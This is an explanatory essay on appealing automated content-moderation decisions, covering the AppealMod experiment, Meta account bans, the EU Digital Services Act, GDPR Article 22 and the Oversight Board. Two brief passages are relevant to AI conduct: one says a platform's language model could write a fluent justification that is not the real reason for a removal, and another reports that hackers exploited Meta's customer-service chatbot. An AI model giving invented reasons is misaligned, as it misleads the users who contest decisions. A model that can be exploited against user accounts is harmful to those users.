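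The other kind of error is applying a pattern that holds in general to a person it doesn't fit. A health model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the reasoning doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual "if you weren't vegan, your predicted risk would be low" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see the flaw. The bus post was misjudged in the same way, since most posts with that slur probably are attacks. But its writer already knows what happened on the bus and only needs to learn that the rule has an exception.

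Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, with help from a case worker who knows the system. They limit the number because repeated queries can reveal private data or let someone copy the model. In moderation, abusers could also use the queries to learn how to evade the classifier, though they can already do that by posting trial messages.

The most useful query for the bus post would swap the two people, so that the writer uses the slur. A score that stays at 0.91 would be good evidence of a mistake. Huang and Grote's general rule doesn't quite cover this case, because it concerns decisions that change when they shouldn't, and here the score fails to change when it should. Moderation rules often depend on who is speaking and why, so this kind of failure may be the more common one.

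Huang and Grote's argument is philosophical, and they didn't test it on users. They also assume that the decision is fully automated. If a person makes the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation, the user has to understand how that person used the recommendation. Huang and Grote leave that case for later work.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal at all in a large online experiment. None of the designs made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

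This result comes from participants judging hypothetical cases. Atreja and colleagues point out that the participants' appeals could not change the unfavourable outcome, and people may reasonably see no fairness in an appeal that always fails.

Studies of other kinds of decision are more positive. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes an experiment in which a group divided something among its members, and being able to correct or appeal the result made it seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study that found a benefit from contestability but none from human oversight. The difference from moderation may depend on whether an appeal can change anything, or people may feel differently about moderation. An experiment with real removals and reversals could test these explanations.

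An appeal process can be worth having even if it doesn't change how users feel. In the 2020 experiment, participants who had space to write used it to defend their behaviour, add context and question the policy, and many asked for a human. The context is useful to a reviewer however the user feels about the process. Users also don't benefit from being satisfied with the process if their harmless posts stay down.

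### Making an appeal take more effort

Appeals take up reviewers' time, and many of them are hopeless or abusive. On Reddit, a banned user could appeal with a single sentence, and a volunteer moderator might then spend a long time reading the user's history and asking questions. Atreja and colleagues built AppealMod, a bot that requires banned users to fill in a form before any moderator sees their appeal.

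Users copy out the reason for the ban, describe in their own words the rule they broke, explain what led them to act as they did, and say whether they would behave differently in future. They then choose which of five comments the subreddit should allow. If they don't finish, the bot keeps all their messages hidden from the moderators, and if they do, a person decides the appeal.

The team tested the bot for four months in 2022 on r/pics, a picture-sharing subreddit with over 29 million members. It randomly assigned the 880 users who appealed a permanent ban either to Reddit's usual process or to the form.

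| | Usual process | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Seen by moderators | 438 | 131 |
| Answered by moderators | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals seen | 58 | 5 |
| Bans lifted | 48 | 42 |

The form took a median of under five minutes, yet 70% of users did not complete it. Moderators saw far fewer appeals and far less abuse, but lifted nearly as many bans. Atreja and colleagues trained a program on earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether the appeal would succeed. Users whose predicted chance of success was ten percentage points higher had 40% higher odds of completing the form, so those who gave up tended to have weaker appeals.

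The form clearly helped the moderators, but it is less certain whether it harmed users. The difference between 48 and 42 successful appeals isn't statistically significant, but an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 24 fewer successful appeals among the 442 users to 11 more. The experiment was too small to rule out that the form stopped a substantial share of the users who deserved to return. A user's chance of getting any answer from a moderator also fell from 60% to 24%.

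Atreja and colleagues write that users who abandoned their appeals were either insincere or toxic. But 259 of the 311 abandoned appeals weren't toxic by the team's own measure, and nobody checked how many of those were insincere. The team acknowledges that people whose first language isn't English may have dropped out more often, since the form was only in English, but it collected no demographic data. Some of the abandoned appeals may also have come from spam bots, which can't fill in forms.

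I expect such a form to deter innocent users most if its questions stay as they are, because every question about behaviour assumes that the ban was right. The moderators interviewed for the design favoured users who apologized and were less likely to unban those who didn't accept their mistake, but the writer of the bus post didn't make one.

A fairer appeal form would first ask users whether they broke the rule, and send those who answer no straight to a moderator.

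Another problem is that an appeal can be scored as toxic because it mentions the original abuse. Atreja and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective, which gave a score of 0.8 to a user who was only admitting to an earlier insult and apologizing for it. The writer of the bus post would have to mention the slur again to explain the post. AppealMod doesn't filter appeals by score, and its moderators had opposed doing so because a bot might ignore someone who was asking what was wrong with a word. A platform that did filter by score could reject the appeal for the same reason it removed the post.

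The form also raised the reversal rate, the share of reviewed appeals in which the first decision changes, to 32%, compared with 11% under the usual process. The original bans were no better or worse, and only the mix of appeals that reached a moderator differed.

r/pics may be a special case, since banned users can still look at the pictures. Atreja and colleagues expect more people to complete such a form on Facebook, where a ban from a group also cuts off access to its content. The saving in work would then be smaller.

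### Who should do the second review

An appeal can go to a person who judges the post afresh, to a person who sees the model's verdict, or to another model. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 appeals concern harmless posts that were wrongly removed. The person judging afresh restores 85% of the harmless posts and mistakenly restores 10% of the abusive ones. The person who sees the verdict is equally skilled but defers to it 40% of the time. The second model repeats the first model's mistake on half of the harmless posts and restores 5% of the abusive ones.

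| Second reviewer | Harmless posts restored | Abusive posts restored | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person judging afresh | 255 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 32.5% |
| Person who sees the verdict | 153 of 300 | 42 of 700 | 19.5% |
| Same classifier again | 0 of 300 | 0 of 700 | 0% |
| Different model | 150 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 18.5% |

Rerunning the same classifier on the same text gives the same answer, so it isn't a review. A human reviewer who defers to the first decision is hardly better than a different model at restoring harmless posts. The resulting low reversal rate would look like evidence that the first decisions were good, even though the reviewer had merely repeated many of them.

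Reviewers may defer to a wrong verdict, since wrong suggestions swayed people in experiments by Carton and colleagues and by Sekwenz and colleagues. Snapchat's experienced moderators coped better with wrong tags, so reviewers who know the rules well may resist a wrong verdict, at least when they have time to read the post.

Hiding the platform's verdict from reviewers is hard, because a reviewer working through a queue of appeals knows that the platform has acted against every post in it. The platform could mix in posts that it left up, including some that users had reported, and ask the reviewer only whether each post breaks the rule. It can still show the user's explanation, as long as the mixed-in posts also come with some context.

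People also seem to care who reviews an appeal. *Fair and Responsible AI* cites research in which people saw a review by the original decision-maker as less fair than one by somebody new. A second model from the same company, trained on the same data, might not count as a new reviewer.

A different model reviewing appeals can read a long conversation in seconds, works in many languages and doesn't suffer from reading abuse all day. But harmless posts reach an appeal because the first system got them wrong, so the second model has to be accurate on those posts in particular, and its average accuracy doesn't measure that. Meta claims that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, but this doesn't show how often those systems would make the same mistakes as one another.

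One way to use a model safely is to let it grant appeals but never reject them. In the example, the different model would restore 185 posts and pass the other 815 to people who judge them afresh. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they would restore about 128 of the remaining 150 harmless posts, for a total of 278 of the 300. That is more than people would restore by themselves, and they would review almost a fifth fewer posts. However, about 102 abusive posts would also be restored, compared with 70 if people judged every appeal, so a platform shouldn't use this method for threats.

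### Account bans and AI-handled appeals at Meta

In 2026, users of Facebook and Instagram complained that they had lost whole accounts and could contact only automated systems. Most cases reported in the press concern alleged fraud or child exploitation rather than abusive language, but they show what happens when the appeal process fails.

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that she could talk only to AI chatbots, which couldn't solve the problem. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that draws on CBC News, Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and told her she couldn't appeal again. She never learned which rule her Facebook account had broken, so under Huang and Grote's definition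 she had nothing to contest the decision with.

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused them of fraud and denied their appeal after a week, with the message "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes their case from a *New York Times* investigation. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts because of alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and then restored it a second time.

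More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. The Oversight Board received over 750 eligible public comments on its account case, largely from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta's decisions seemed automatic even on appeal. Some opened a new account to pay for Meta's premium support, and Meta disabled that account too, for evading the ban.

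These accounts can't show how common such mistakes are. The people who sign petitions and write to the Board are those with a grievance, and some of them may have broken the rules. Several users got their accounts back only after a newspaper asked about them, which is stronger evidence because Meta's own review should have found those errors.

Meta's spokesman replied that older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* raised, and that the new classifiers make fewer mistakes. That may be a fair defence of the new classifiers, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed, since a working appeal process should catch mistakes whichever tool made them.

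The sources also conflict on who decides appeals. Constantin writes that Meta said in March that AI would handle them. According to Meta's own description, expert teams make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but in its announcement from the same week, Meta promises only that people will "play a key role" in them, which could mean checking a sample of the decisions. Ault's case closed within minutes. Software may have rejected it, a person may have decided very quickly, or no review may have begun, and users can't tell which. Meta could clear this up by stating in each outcome whether a person made the decision, and the Oversight Board has asked platforms to disclose the part that automation plays in reviews.

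Meta's separate AI support assistant typically answers in under five seconds and can show users the status of an appeal. Giving such a tool the power to restore accounts would be dangerous. In May, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin. A chatbot that can't restore accounts is safer, but it leaves people like Ault stuck unless it can pass them to a person who can.

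The Oversight Board wants users to be able to give written reasons for an appeal and platforms to prioritize human review in "edge cases". Those cases are hard to identify. Selecting cases where the classifier is uncertain would miss the bus post, and also an account that hackers used to post obviously illegal material. The user's written reasons are a better guide, because "I was quoting him" or "someone stole my account" can mark a case as doubtful even when the classifier's confidence is high.

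## Laws and independent bodies that require reasons and review

Jasmine Ault, the Toronto user who never learned which rule her Facebook account had broken, had to rely on what Meta chose to tell her. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) would have entitled her to a reason, a review not decided by software alone, and an outside opinion if she lost the review. The act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to the rest since February 2024.

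### The chain of duties in the Digital Services Act

| Article | What the writer of the bus post can expect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | A statement of reasons for the removal | Only as specific as is "reasonably possible" |
| 20 | A free complaint to the platform, not decided by software alone | No fixed deadline for an answer |
| 21 | A decision from a certified outside body | The platform need not follow it |
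| 24(5) | A copy of the statement in a public database | The post itself is not in the database |

Article 17 covers any company that stores content for its users. When the company removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, it must tell the user what it did and for how long, and which facts it relied on. It must also say whether automated tools found the post or made the decision, which law or rule the post broke and why, and how to challenge the decision.

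For the bus post, a compliant notice might read: "We removed your post throughout the EU because it broke our rule against insulting people with slurs. Software found the post and decided to remove it. The post contains a slur that seems to be aimed at another user. You can complain to us, go to a certified dispute body or go to court." Most of this is boilerplate. The user can dispute only the third sentence, which a platform could easily replace with a restatement of the rule. But Article 17 also requires the notice to be clear enough that the user can use the remedies effectively, and a notice containing only the words "hate speech" should not meet that requirement.

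The article does less to ensure that the stated reasons are the real ones. A platform could remove the bus post because it scored 0.91, then have a language model write a fluent justification. An invented justification might break the law, since the platform has to give the facts it actually relied on, but the person who wrote the post would have no way to detect it.

Some users get no notice when their content is removed. The DSA does not require notices for bulk deceptive content such as spam, and Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) excludes such removals from its figures. Between early 2024 and early 2025, the share of other removals that came with a notice rose from 81% to 90% on Facebook and from 79% to 95% on Instagram. Meta attributes the rise partly to an Oversight Board recommendation and partly to regulation. Facebook removed 790 million eligible items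 in the first quarter of 2025, so up to 79 million removals came without a notice. The figures cover all notices delivered, whether or not they gave any explanation.

Article 20 requires platforms to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision. Both the person who wrote a post and anyone who reported it can complain, so someone who receives and reports "Nobody wants you on our bus, [slur]" can challenge a decision to leave it up. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Whatever the outcome, the platform must send the complainant a reasoned answer that mentions the outside bodies.

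These answers must come "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and a platform may not rely on automated means alone. This seems to rule out a system that rejects appeals by itself while staff check a small sample, because each rejection would be fully automated. But the article doesn't specify how much a person has to do. A reviewer who confirms the classifier's decision after a five-second glance may satisfy the article while repeating many of the classifier's mistakes.

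Read literally, the article also forbids a system that restores posts automatically and sends only the doubtful appeals to people, because it covers successful complaints too. The poster would welcome a quick restoration, but the person who reported the post might not, so there is some reason for the rule. However, it makes one of the cheaper ways of correcting wrongful removals legally risky.

The smallest companies are exempt from Articles 20, 21 and 24(5), so a forum with a handful of employees doesn't have to run an appeal system, though it still has to explain removals.

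Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to any certified out-of-court body that covers it. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Platforms have to engage with it in good faith, but they don't have to carry out its decision. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, attribute this to experts' and policymakers' fear that binding rulings would privatize the courts. The user can still sue, and a court's judgment is binding.

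### What the public database shows about the reasons

Article 24(5) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to send every statement of reasons to the European Commission for inclusion in the DSA Transparency Database. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the database as publicly accessible and machine-readable. In principle, anyone can see how often a platform removes posts as hate speech and how often software made the decision.

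Two studies from the database's first months found the reasons hard to use. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million statements. One of the most common reasons was that content fell outside the "scope of platform service", a label that doesn't identify a harm or give the user anything to contest. Platforms mostly reported using software to find and decide cases. X reported using no automation, which is hard to believe for a platform of its size.

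Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all X's. They attributed this partly to the database's structure, which didn't always suit what platforms had to report.

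Both studies are three years old, and platforms may have improved since, but the problems remain. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission met the largest platforms and national regulators to discuss the database and the platforms' periodic transparency reports. Its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists data quality, the labels for types of violation and inconsistent application of the rules among the topics.

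Even perfect records wouldn't show whether a platform was right to remove a post, because the database doesn't contain the posts and the law bars platforms from including personal data. Researchers can count how many posts a platform removed for hate speech, but they can't find out that one of them described an insult on a bus. The database lets them identify vague reasons but not check whether a specific reason is correct.

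### Meta's appeal form

In October 2025, the European Commission announced that Facebook and Instagram appeared to lack both a simple way to report illegal content and an effective way to challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users could not explain why they disagreed with a decision or attach evidence, so the writer of the bus post could have appealed but could not have pointed out that the slur was a quotation.

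Under the DSA, a very large platform can avoid a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover by agreeing to binding changes before the final decision (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Meta settled in this way, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

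The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users who appeal Meta's moderation decisions will get a text box for their explanation and can attach up to three files. People reporting illegal content will reach the form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will choose from common categories of illegal content and no longer have to write a legal explanation. Meta will also drop manipulative wording, such as prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting.

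The text box is an improvement for posts that a classifier misread. The files should help people whose case depends on evidence outside the post, such as the owner of a hacked account. People in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment struggled to argue a legal case even when they picked the right provision, so changing reporting to a list of categories will probably produce more reports. But each report will contain less information, and reviewers often need context to recognise abuse.

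The Commission reached this point 31 months after opening its proceedings, and the four months for compliance will bring European users' wait for a text box to almost three years.

Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), argues that wrongful account bans remain unsolved. A text box and attachments will probably not be enough to overturn a questionable ban, especially if Meta also automates much of its complaint handling. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, says the group has documented more than 700 cases across Europe this year, over 360 of them in the EU. She wants Meta to disclose who will examine the evidence and how much of that work software will do. She also wants the Commission to press Meta to set clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

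Like the petition against Meta's bans, these 700 cases can't show how common wrongful bans are. The demand for deadlines is still reasonable, because Article 20 only requires platforms to act without undue delay. Article 20 already forbids decisions by software alone, so Meta's answer on who examines the evidence would also help show whether it complies. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case doesn't mean it found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting. It reserves the right to open new proceedings but currently has none open on Meta's moderation or complaint system.

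### Appeals Centre Europe

Eleven bodies hold certificates under Article 21. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube and Google Maps, and publishes detailed figures. It checks whether a platform's decision was consistent with its own policies, with reference to human rights.

Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time. That figure covers only decisions people chose to dispute, so it can't serve as an error rate for all the platforms' decisions. It also isn't specific to abusive language, because the disputes include more than 1,000 cases of suspected scams that platforms had left up. The centre found against the platform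 in 86% of those cases, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* (2026).

An earlier report, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), covers April 2025 to March 2026 and gives separate results for abuse cases in which its staff saw the content.

| Platform's decision | Overturned | Upheld | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
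| Removed as hate speech | 35 | 42 | 45% |
| Removed as harassment or bullying | 17 | 23 | 43% |
| Left up after a report of hate speech | 1,006 | 427 | 70% |
| Left up after a report of harassment or bullying | 29 | 50 | 37% |

The 70% is less damning than it looks, because specialist organisations probably supplied most of those cases. Three groups that monitor hate speech in Slovakia, Poland and the Balkan diaspora brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the centre reviewed about posts left up, and won 68% of them. These groups know the rules and choose clear examples. The Slovak group won 84% of its cases, most of them about posts in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that nobody had assessed. This is evidence of a gap in the moderation of Slovak, though it doesn't measure the gap's size.

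The bus post belongs in the first row, which is based on only 77 cases. Its writer would also need the platform to hand over the deleted post, and platforms often don't. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the centre asked Google for more than 850 items that it could not see publicly, and Google supplied two. In the earlier period, platforms withheld the content in about two-thirds of the decisions on removed posts. If hate speech cases follow that average, the writer had roughly a one in three chance that anyone outside the platform would read the post and, if someone did, about a 15% chance of winning.

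If the centre doesn't receive the content within 30 days, it can make a "default decision" in the user's favour. These made up 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions, or 72%. The centre makes them without examining the post, and the platform can ignore them. Withholding content hurts posters more than reporters, because the centre can still view a post that is online but not one that the platform has deleted.

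Users whose accounts are suspended fare worst. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150, and it overturned about a third of the suspensions it reviewed. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Sometimes platforms said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. Meta has since improved somewhat, according to the centre's November report. The centre does not handle disputes about hacked accounts.

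Winning a dispute over abuse that a platform left up rarely gets the abuse removed. Of the more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. In the rest, platforms rejected the decision or didn't reply. In a case about racist comments after a Champions League match, the centre found against Meta on all 20 posts it reviewed, but several stayed online.

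One exception involved a Romanian user who lost a TikTok account over a post that the platform considered hate speech. The centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended restoring it and deleting the strike. TikTok told the centre that it had done so.

The centre took 65 days on average to decide, which is within the legal limit of 90 days but far too slow for a post like Francie Latour's. It has since cut the average by two weeks.

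### Who pays for outside review

The certified bodies charge users nothing, and the platforms pay the fees whichever side wins. Sullivan and colleagues think this has turned a system meant to improve moderation into one that rewards a high volume of cases. They have an interest in fewer cases, because they work with the platforms and Sullivan's Digital Trust and Safety Partnership runs an industry working group on the subject. But their argument draws on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that influenced the Commission's first draft of the law.

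In that experiment, participants played a game that imitated content moderation. Adding an outside dispute body made the platform's decisions more accurate only when the complainant paid a substantial fee that was refunded on winning, the platform paid only if it lost, and the body's ruling was binding. The final DSA made the fee optional and nominal, and the rulings non-binding. Competition then removed the fee, because users can choose their body and one that charges loses business to those that don't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a fee of €5 but never collected it, and Hungary abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

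A small fee discourages weak complaints. Suppose restoring a post is worth €20 to its writer, who loses €5 if the complaint fails. Complaining is worthwhile if the probability *p* of winning satisfies 20*p* > 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 20%. Without a fee, complaining is worthwhile even with a 1% chance of winning.

The fee would fall unfairly on people who report abuse. A group that filed 1,000 complaints and won 68% of them would lose about €1,600 for doing work that benefits everyone the posts attack. The fee also wouldn't stop platforms from withholding content or failing to carry out rulings, the two problems clearest in the Appeals Centre's figures. Charging platforms more for each case in which they fail to send the content would address the first problem more directly.

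A user may also have to work out which body to use. Appeals Centre Europe applies the platforms' rules and doesn't decide whether a post is illegal. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which began work in September, takes complaints about illegal content, including complaints about suspensions that a platform justified on that ground.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law allows it or the person consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view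 and contest the decision.

Whether this protects the writer of the bus post depends on the word "significant". Losing one post probably doesn't count, but losing an account that supports a business very likely does. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to X, whose software had reduced the visibility of an account that a user relied on for his work, after he posted about an EU proposal on child abuse material.

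The GDPR also gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The Court suggested that the company might instead tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the material to a regulator or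 a court, which then weighs her interests against the company's.

For moderation, the words "actually applied" set a stricter standard than the DSA does. They require something close to faithfulness, which a justification written by a language model after the decision would not provide. But the right covers only automated decisions with significant effects, so it would apply more readily to an account ban than to a deleted post. A counterfactual also has the limits that Huang and Grote identified, since a user who learns that the bus post would have stayed up without the slur still doesn't learn that the rule has an exception.

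Having a person approve the software's output does not necessarily exempt a platform from Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a moderator's review might not count as human involvement if the moderator almost always confirms the classifier's score, though the Court has not applied this reasoning to moderation.

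In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. Under the proposal, a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could make it. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council to become law.

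### The American dispute over compelled explanations

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make private companies speak, and so its power to make platforms give reasons. Texas and Florida included such requirements in 2021 laws meant to stop large platforms from discriminating against political views. The Texas law requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post, to accept an appeal and to decide it within 14 working days. The Florida law requires a "thorough rationale" within seven days of every removal, plus an explanation of how the platform found the post and of any algorithm it used. A user could win up to $100,000 for each violation.

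Two federal appeals courts ruled on these duties in 2022, and both used the test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising. Under that test, a government may require a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. The courts disagreed about what counts as a burden.

The Eleventh Circuit blocked Florida's explanation requirement. It noted that YouTube alone had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter, and reasoned that having to explain each removal, under the threat of huge damages, would make platforms moderate less. The court considered moderation protected expression, so it found that the requirement burdened speech.

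The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas requirement. It held that the platforms had to show that explaining their decisions would discourage protected speech, and that the expense of building a notice and appeal system was irrelevant. The platforms already gave reasons for many removals, and the court found that they hadn't proved any such effect.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both judgments because neither court had considered the full range of services that the laws covered. It held that the way a platform selects and arranges posts in its main feed is expression that the First Amendment protects. It left the lower courts to decide, for each type of service, whether the duty to provide explanations unduly burdens expression, and both cases went back to the trial courts.

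Justice Alito, writing separately with two colleagues, pointed out that platforms already had to explain their decisions to users under the DSA. He suggested that the lower courts look at whether this had chilled the platforms' speech. Platforms have sent billions of statements of reasons under the DSA and still moderate on a huge scale, so the burden doesn't seem to have stopped them. But many of the statements are so generic that they may have taken little effort to write. Language models should also weaken the argument that explaining decisions is too burdensome, since they can easily write a specific reason for each removal.

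In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a third court, the Ninth Circuit, blocked part of a California law that made platforms report publicly how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and similar categories. It found that this forced companies to state opinions on contested political questions. Telling a user that a post broke rule H1 because it aimed a slur at someone is closer to stating a fact, though "this post is hateful" is arguably an opinion too. A law that required platforms to cite their own policy and the words at issue would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that required them to justify the policy.

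No federal law requires an American platform to explain why it removed a post as abusive. The writer of the bus post would have to rely on the promises in the platform's own terms.

### Voluntary standards and the Oversight Board

Campaigners proposed the DSA's main ideas before they became law. In the 2018 Santa Clara Principles, a group of civil society organisations and academics asked platforms to publish numbers on what they remove, notify each affected user and offer an appeal. The notice should identify the content, the specific rule and how the platform found the post. Someone who wasn't involved in the first decision should hear the appeal, and the user should be able to submit more information and receive reasons for the outcome. A revised version in 2021 added principles on automation, cultural understanding and government involvement in removals.

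The original principles ask for more than the DSA on two points. They require a new reviewer, while the DSA requires only that qualified staff supervise the decision and that software doesn't make it alone. They also called in 2018 for users to be able to explain their appeals, which Meta has now promised to allow through a text box. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Reddit were among a dozen companies that endorsed the principles. Facebook's endorsement didn't give its users a way to explain an appeal, which suggests that an unenforced public promise changes less than a legal case does, even a slow one.

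Meta went further than most companies by setting up the Oversight Board, which issued its first decisions in January 2021. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law, so it has more power over these cases than the bodies certified under Article 21. Its policy recommendations aren't binding, but they have had effects, such as the rise in user notices. The Board takes up a tiny share of the cases users submit and covers only Meta's services. Meta funds it through a trust, which also gave Appeals Centre Europe its start-up grant.

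The Oversight Board is examining how companies should use language models to moderate content. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened the inquiry on 1 October with a call for public comments on how the models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, what users should learn about the system, and how to test and audit it. The questions about users cover appeals and reviews. The Board intends its guidance for the whole industry.

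When Meta announced its new systems in March, the Board welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users. It also warned that language models have biases, invent facts and struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. A notice with an invented fact would be worse than a vague notice, because the writer of the bus post might spend the whole appeal rebutting something the post never contained.

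The Board will draw on early access to Meta's new enforcement system, which gives it evidence that no regulator or researcher has published, perhaps including how the system handles a slur that someone quotes only to report it. But the access is confidential, so if the Board's report gives principles without error rates, outsiders still won't be able to check Meta's claim that the new systems make fewer mistakes than people.

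## Using corrected decisions to improve the classifier

A successful appeal restores one post, but the system that removed it will keep removing similar posts unless someone also corrects the system. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a case in which Meta had not made that correction even after 210 successful appeals.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person lying on the ground. Facebook removed it 16 months later. A reviewer had mistakenly added the picture to a bank of banned images, and Meta's software automatically removes posts that match images in the bank. Of the 215 people who appealed removals of the cartoon, 210 won, but the picture stayed in the bank.

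Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter this kind of bank, and a high rate of successful appeals triggered an alert to its engineers. The alert went off, but the picture was still in the bank a month later, and the Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people who could remove it. The user who brought the case had lost the appeal inside Meta because the reviewer upheld the removal under a different rule. Meta did not accept that both decisions were wrong until the Board chose the case. It then restored the remaining posts and cancelled the strikes.

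Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes how teams correct mistaken bans. Some use an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses the ban on an item after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of the appeals against it succeed. Reviewers then look at the item again and, if it is harmless, move it to an "ignore" bank so that the software won't remove it in future. For some banks, teams pull out items with many appeals within 48 hours.

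A breaker set to ten successful appeals would have tripped early in this case, but it might not have prevented any removals. The cartoon was 16 months old when the software caught it, which suggests the software was scanning old posts. If it removed all the copies in one scan, the breaker could only have brought them back sooner.

Meta refused to publish its banks' error rates for each policy, arguing that a later stage of moderation may correct an earlier error. This argument is weak here because the appeals corrected the decisions on 210 posts but left the error in the bank.

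### Six steps from a reversal to a correction

Correcting a classifier takes more work than deleting an entry from a list, because the classifier has no entry for the bus post, only settings it learned from thousands of examples.

1. Record the reversal and the reason for it. For the bus post, the record should include the text, the score of 0.91, the threshold, the versions of the classifier and the rule, and a reason such as "reports a slur that someone else used". "Restored" alone would tell the developers almost nothing.

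2. Sort the reversal by its cause. The classifier may have misread the post, or the user may have supplied evidence that the classifier never had, such as proof that a hacker wrote it. The platform may have changed the rule since the removal. A moderator may also have restored the post out of goodwill. The r/pics moderators favoured banned users who apologized, so some of their reversals were probably forgiveness. Training on those would teach a classifier that the original insults were acceptable.

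3. Have somebody else label the post without knowing its history. This person sees the post, its context and the rule, but not the classifier's verdict or the outcome of the appeal. If the two people disagree, an expert decides.

4. Change the part of the system that caused the mistake. The table below lists the main possibilities.

5. Test the change on new and old cases. The new cases are the bus post and others like it. The old ones are posts that the system already handled correctly, including attacks that use the same slur. If the change also lets through "Nobody wants you on our bus, [slur]", it has failed.

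6. Release the change to a small share of posts first, and keep the old version so that the platform can go back to it. Then run the corrected system on earlier removals, restore the posts it would now allow, after a person has checked them, and delete their strikes.

| Where the mistake arose | What to change |
|---|---|
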